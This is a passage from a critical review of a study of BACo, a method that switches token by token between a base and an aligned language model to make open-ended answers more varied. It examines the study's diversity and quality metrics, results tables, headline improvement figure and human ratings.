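The trials cover three open-ended tasks. NoveltyBench has short prompts, such as a request to name a capital city in Africa. WildChat's prompts usually lead to longer answers. In Narrative-Discourse, the model gets the title and opening events of a film plot and has to write the rest.

Most of the results are for Llama-3-8B and its aligned version. Wang and colleagues also ran NoveltyBench with OLMo-2-7B and its aligned version. They sampled ten answers to each prompt, usually at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9.

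Each group of ten was scored with 11 measures of diversity. The lexical measures include distinct-n, its length-corrected form and Self-BLEU. The semantic ones include embedding distance, the Vendi score, the number of equivalence clusters and semantic entropy.

The two measures of quality are a reward model's score and the answer's perplexity under the aligned model, which is the exponential of the average −log p over the answer's tokens. High perplexity counts as low quality. Gibberish has high perplexity, but so does a good idea that the aligned model would rarely write. Perplexity therefore favors answers close to the aligned model's own.

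### How Coverage and Dominance work

Every method trades off diversity against quality. Changing a method's setting, such as the temperature or the switching threshold, produces a curve of possible results. Wang and colleagues plot this curve for each of the 22 pairs of a diversity measure and a quality measure, then summarize the curves with two scores.

Coverage is the area under a method's curve. To make different measures comparable, they first rescale both axes, using the base and aligned models at temperature 1.0 as reference points:

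quality position = (quality − base quality) / (aligned quality − base quality)

diversity position = (diversity − aligned diversity) / (maximum diversity − aligned diversity)

The aligned model therefore scores 1 for quality and 0 for diversity. Results outside 0 to 1 on either axis don't count.

In the pilot, the base model averaged 8.13 clusters and a reward of 1.28, while the aligned model averaged 2.58 clusters and a reward of 7.62. If a switching rule gave 6 clusters and a reward of 5, its quality position would be 3.72/6.34, or 0.59, and its diversity position would be 3.42/7.42, or 0.46. A curve from the base model through this point to the aligned model would have a Coverage of about 0.45.

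A straight line between the two models would give a Coverage of about 0.37 in this example. One could match or beat that line without switching models within an answer, by having the base model write some of the ten answers and the aligned model write the others. The average reward would change in proportion to the mix, and the number of clusters would be at least as high as on the line if the two models' answers rarely fell into the same cluster. A Coverage of around 0.4 may therefore be only slightly better than this simple mixture.

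Wang and colleagues tested a pool with half its answers from each model but didn't vary the proportions, so the pool has no Coverage score. In Zhang and colleagues' mathematics experiment, mixing the models within an answer beat a control of this kind.

Dominance compares methods directly. Wang and colleagues pool the results of all the methods and keep only the Pareto frontier, the results for which no other result is at least as good on both axes and better on one. Along each axis, they assign each point on the frontier the stretch that extends halfway to its neighbors. A method's share is the total length of its stretches divided by the length of the frontier along that axis. Dominance is the harmonic mean of the two shares, so a method with 60% of the frontier along one axis and 30% along the other has a Dominance of 40%.

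Dominance depends on which methods are in the comparison. BACo's best rule has a Dominance of 39.9% on NoveltyBench when it is BACo's only entry, but 14.3% when seven BACo rules are candidates for the same frontier. Methods with many settings also have more chances to reach the frontier than those with only one.

### Results on the three tasks

The table gives Coverage for the base and aligned models at various temperatures, and for Nudging and BACo at various thresholds. "All" averages the lexical and semantic results.

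| Task and type of diversity | Base | Aligned | Nudging | BACo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench, all | 0.142 | 0.200 | 0.176 | 0.474 |
| NoveltyBench, semantic | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.161 | 0.452 |
| WildChat, all | 0.000 | 0.165 | 0.408 | 0.463 |
| WildChat, semantic | 0.000 | 0.077 | 0.387 | 0.454 |
| Long stories, all | 0.152 | 0.194 | 0.199 | 0.271 |
| Long stories, semantic | 0.153 | 0.106 | 0.194 | 0.174 |
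| Average of the tasks, all | 0.098 | 0.186 | 0.261 | 0.403 |
| Average of the tasks, semantic | 0.098 | 0.104 | 0.247 | 0.360 |

The aligned model had low semantic scores, which means that raising its temperature added little variety in meaning relative to the quality lost. BACo did much better on average, with more than three times the aligned model's semantic Coverage.

BACo's lead over Nudging is less consistent. About 70% of it comes from NoveltyBench, which has the shortest answers. On WildChat the two methods are fairly close, and on long stories Nudging has higher semantic Coverage. With the OLMo-2 models on NoveltyBench, Nudging also has higher overall Coverage, at 0.281 compared with BACo's 0.236.

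Nudging's scores are surprising because its rule hands the aligned model the choices where many tokens are plausible. However, a low threshold still leaves many of those choices to the base model, and Coverage is measured across the whole range of thresholds.

Dominance gives a different ranking. BACo supplies 40.5% of the best trade-offs for semantic diversity, compared with 29.2% for the aligned model. The aligned model leads on lexical diversity, by 49.0% to 24.9%, and therefore overall, by 39.0% to 32.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute its lexical lead to high temperatures, which produce long, poor answers full of unusual words. That doesn't explain why the aligned model also leads on semantic diversity for long stories, by 41.2% to 24.2%. With OLMo-2, BACo has the highest Dominance, at 44.0%, and Nudging has only 5.5% despite its higher Coverage.

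BACo took 22.9 seconds per answer on one A100 graphics processor, compared with 9.8 for the aligned model alone and 90.5 for writing the answers one after another in a single conversation.

### The 21.3% headline

The paper's best-known result is a "21.3% joint improvement in diversity and quality". Wang and colleagues repeat the figure in their conference abstract, and *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a thesis by one of the paper's authors, describes it as a gain over the strongest methods that need no retraining. None of these sources shows how the figure was calculated.

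The 21.3% improvement reported for BACo seems to be the difference between two Coverage scores, BACo's 0.474 on NoveltyBench and Nudging's 0.261 average over all three tasks. The same subtraction for random switching gives 0.451 − 0.261 = 0.190, which matches its reported 19.0% improvement. Elsewhere, the paper also reports a Coverage difference of 0.298 as 29.8%.

If this is the source, the headline figure compares BACo on one task with Nudging on three. Comparing them on the same tasks gives a difference of 0.142 over all three, or 0.298 on NoveltyBench alone. Either way, the figure is a difference in area under a curve, so it doesn't mean that the answers were 21.3% more varied or better.

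### Random switching

If alignment's loss of diversity occurs in a few kinds of token, it should matter a great deal which tokens each model writes. Wang and colleagues used NoveltyBench to compare seven rules for choosing which model writes each token, including one that chooses at random. The table gives the Coverage for each rule.

| How the rule chooses | Lexical | Semantic | All |
|---|---|---|---|
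| Punctuation, then top-1 probability | 0.495 | 0.452 | 0.474 |
| At random | 0.493 | 0.409 | 0.451 |
| Punctuation, then entropy | 0.466 | 0.427 | 0.446 |
| Function words, then top-1 probability | 0.435 | 0.406 | 0.421 |
| Top-1 probability | 0.433 | 0.397 | 0.415 |
| Function words | 0.419 | 0.382 | 0.401 |
| Another model's judgment | 0.302 | 0.254 | 0.278 |

Random switching came second, with about 92% of the best rule's gain over the aligned model and about 87% of its gain in semantic Coverage. Most of the benefit on this task therefore came from mixing the two models rather than from the choice of switching rule.

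Wang and colleagues call random switching's success superficial because it produced none of the best trade-offs between quality and diversity when they measured diversity by semantic entropy. But it scored higher on semantic Coverage than four of the six other rules, so it wasn't weak on every semantic measure.

The function-word rule comes closest to the idea of using the aligned model for style and the base model for ideas. It uses the base model only where both models propose a content word, not a function word (a grammatical word such as "the" or "of"). Its semantic Coverage was lower than random switching's, but this may partly reflect a narrow range of settings, since the rule has no threshold to adjust.

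Random switching performed poorly in the Co-LLM experiments, but most of those tests had one right answer, and a single bad token can ruin it. A request for a story or a recommendation leaves more room to recover from a bad token. Random switching in BACo also keeps some safeguards. The aligned model writes the first token, and an answer can end only where the aligned model ranks the end marker first.

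### Switching between two aligned models

Wang and colleagues tested whether any two models would work by applying the best rule to two aligned models, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-11B. Coverage on NoveltyBench fell from 0.474 to 0.014, and semantic Coverage fell from 0.452 to 0.006.

The base model is clearly the source of the variety, but the scoring accounts for part of the drop. Changing the threshold for switching between two similar models changes the answers only a little, so the curve is short and the area under it is small. The aligned model alone scored 0.200 because its temperature could vary.

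### What changes in the answers

When asked for a reputed job in a published NoveltyBench example, the aligned model answered data scientist seven times and pilot three times. BACo's first ten answers included eight different jobs, among them policeman and cook in a Michelin-starred restaurant. All ten began "One reputed job is", but unlike the friendly opening in the metaphor experiment, this fixed opening did not restrict the choice that followed.

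The paper reports semantic entropies of 0.57 for the aligned model and 2.60 for BACo on this prompt. These figures aren't comparable because the BACo group contains 20 answers, and ten answers can have an entropy of at most ln 10, or 2.30. One of the 20 "jobs" is also an invitation to click for more information, so some of BACo's variety is worthless.

Answers tend to end too soon when the base model writes more of them. Asked for a joke, BACo once wrote "Here's one for ya." and stopped. In another example, the prompt asks for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, and the models use greedy decoding:

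| Threshold | Girl and dog | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (base model only) | Mary and Spot | 46 |
| 0.9 | Mary and Spot | 45 |
| 0.6 | Mary and Spot | 59 |
| 0.3 | Lily and Max | 85 |
| 0.1 | Sarah and Max | 150 |
| 0 (aligned model only) | Lily and Max | 146 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the story ends after three sentences. Stopping early can prevent endless repetition and is easy to detect and fix by resampling. But short answers tend to raise distinct-n, so some of the measured lexical diversity may come from incomplete answers.

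In all three tasks, the base model wrote most at the start of an answer and less later when the best rule was used. Wang and colleagues suggest that this pattern suits stories, which introduce their characters and conflicts early, better than lists, where each item is a new chance to vary.

### Plots and emotions in long stories

Ordinary measures of diversity in meaning work poorly on long stories. In one published example, the base model's continuations of a film plot include essay instructions and reading-comprehension questions, while the aligned model's are all real stories. Yet semantic entropy was lower for the base model (0.64) than for the aligned one (2.06).

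Wang and colleagues therefore added two measures of story structure. The first locates five turning points in each story, as fractions of its length, and averages the differences between stories. If each turning point comes 10 percentage points later in one story than in another, the distance between the stories is 0.1. The second has a language model rate emotional intensity at intervals through each story and compares the resulting curves.

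On both measures, BACo's stories varied more than the aligned model's at similar perplexity. This is evidence of more varied pacing but weaker evidence of more varied plots, because telling the same events at a different speed would also raise the turning-point score, and two unrelated plots could have turning points in the same places.

### Repetition and checkable tasks

*Beyond Surface Alignment* also reports a repetition test, which sorts pairs of answers from the same method into ranges of similarity. BACo's pairs fell more often into the lower ranges.

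Wang and colleagues also tested BACo on two tasks with checkable answers. On IFEval, BACo's answers were more diverse than the aligned model's at the same accuracy. On GSM8K math problems, BACo's solutions were also more varied, and at some settings at least one of ten attempts was correct for 90% of the problems.

That 90% is a lenient standard, since ten independent attempts with a 21% chance of success each would reach it. BACo also had the better trade-off when the paper plotted the accuracy of single answers. But the diversity scores cover all the sampled solutions, so they don't separate new methods from new wording or new mistakes.

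### Human ratings

Four computer science students compared BACo with the aligned model on 20 prompts each from NoveltyBench and WildChat. For each prompt, they saw three answers from each method, rated the quality of every answer from 1 to 5, and chose the more diverse group and the most creative answer. The table gives the average quality ratings and how often the students chose each method for diversity and creativity.

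| | NoveltyBench: aligned | NoveltyBench: BACo | WildChat: aligned | WildChat: BACo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2.83 | 4.04 | 3.44 | 3.83 |
| Overall diversity | 21.0% | 79.0% | 36.1% | 63.9% |
| Diversity of format | 25.4% | 74.6% | 26.8% | 73.2% |
| Diversity of content | 22.9% | 77.1% | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| Most creative answer | 20.4% | 79.6% | 38.2% | 61.8% |

To compare diversity at equal quality, Wang and colleagues adjusted both methods until their automatic quality scores nearly matched, at 5.93 for the aligned model and 5.85 for BACo. For the aligned model, this meant raising the temperature above its usual setting.

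The published example uses a temperature of 1.45 and a prompt asking for an email from a 74-year-old woman in Corfu inviting her boyfriend in Munich to visit. Two of the aligned model's three emails start well and then turn into strings of unrelated words, while all three of BACo's emails remain readable throughout.

This gibberish also affects the diversity comparison, because students were instructed to choose the other group as more diverse if poor text made one group's diversity hard to judge. A group with broken emails could therefore lose the comparison, whatever ideas those emails contained.

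The study fairly tests whether switching is a better way to gain variety than raising the temperature, and the results strongly favor switching. It doesn't show that people prefer BACo to an aligned model at its normal temperature, which would probably write better but more repetitive answers.

The students' ratings also cast doubt on the automatic quality score. They rated BACo's answers 43% higher on NoveltyBench, and 11% higher on WildChat, than answers that were supposed to be equally good. The reward model evidently penalized gibberish less than people did, so the Coverage scores may overstate the aligned model's performance at high temperatures.

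If switching left style to one model and ideas to the other, BACo's advantage should be larger for content than for format. The advantage was about equal for the two on NoveltyBench and much larger for format on WildChat. Much of the variety that people noticed in the longer answers was therefore in their openings, tone and layout.

The WildChat content result is also uncertain. If all four students judged every prompt, there were 80 judgments, with a standard error of at least 5.6 percentage points. A share of 58.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. The students also agreed little with each other. On Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.24 for content and 0.17 for format. They agreed more about creativity, with a kappa of 0.49.

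### Comparisons by other groups

No other group appears to have published a replication of BACo or a direct comparison with it. In the closest switching experiment, Feng and colleagues found that movie reviews became more diverse with Switch Generation, but they used much longer segments and different measures.

Two other groups combined base and aligned models by layer. Sumita and colleagues scored their merged models by hypervolume, the measure Coverage is based on, but compared them only with temperature sampling.

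Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, restored a block of layers in an aligned model to their pretrained weights. To choose the block, they prompted the model for random characters, such as a whole number from 0 to 5, and measured how much probability went to valid answers and how evenly it was spread among them. They chose the block that gave the most even spread while keeping at least 90% of the aligned model's validity score. For Llama-3.1-8B, they restored six layers.

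The restored models gave more varied answers in creative writing, open-ended questions and mathematics, with little loss of quality. Each also runs as a single model, which avoids the extra computation of running two. Zhang, Wang and Soh compared them with the original aligned models and with a weighted average of the base and aligned weights, but not with token-level switching, so it is unclear whether restoring layers or switching tokens gives the better trade-off between diversity and quality.
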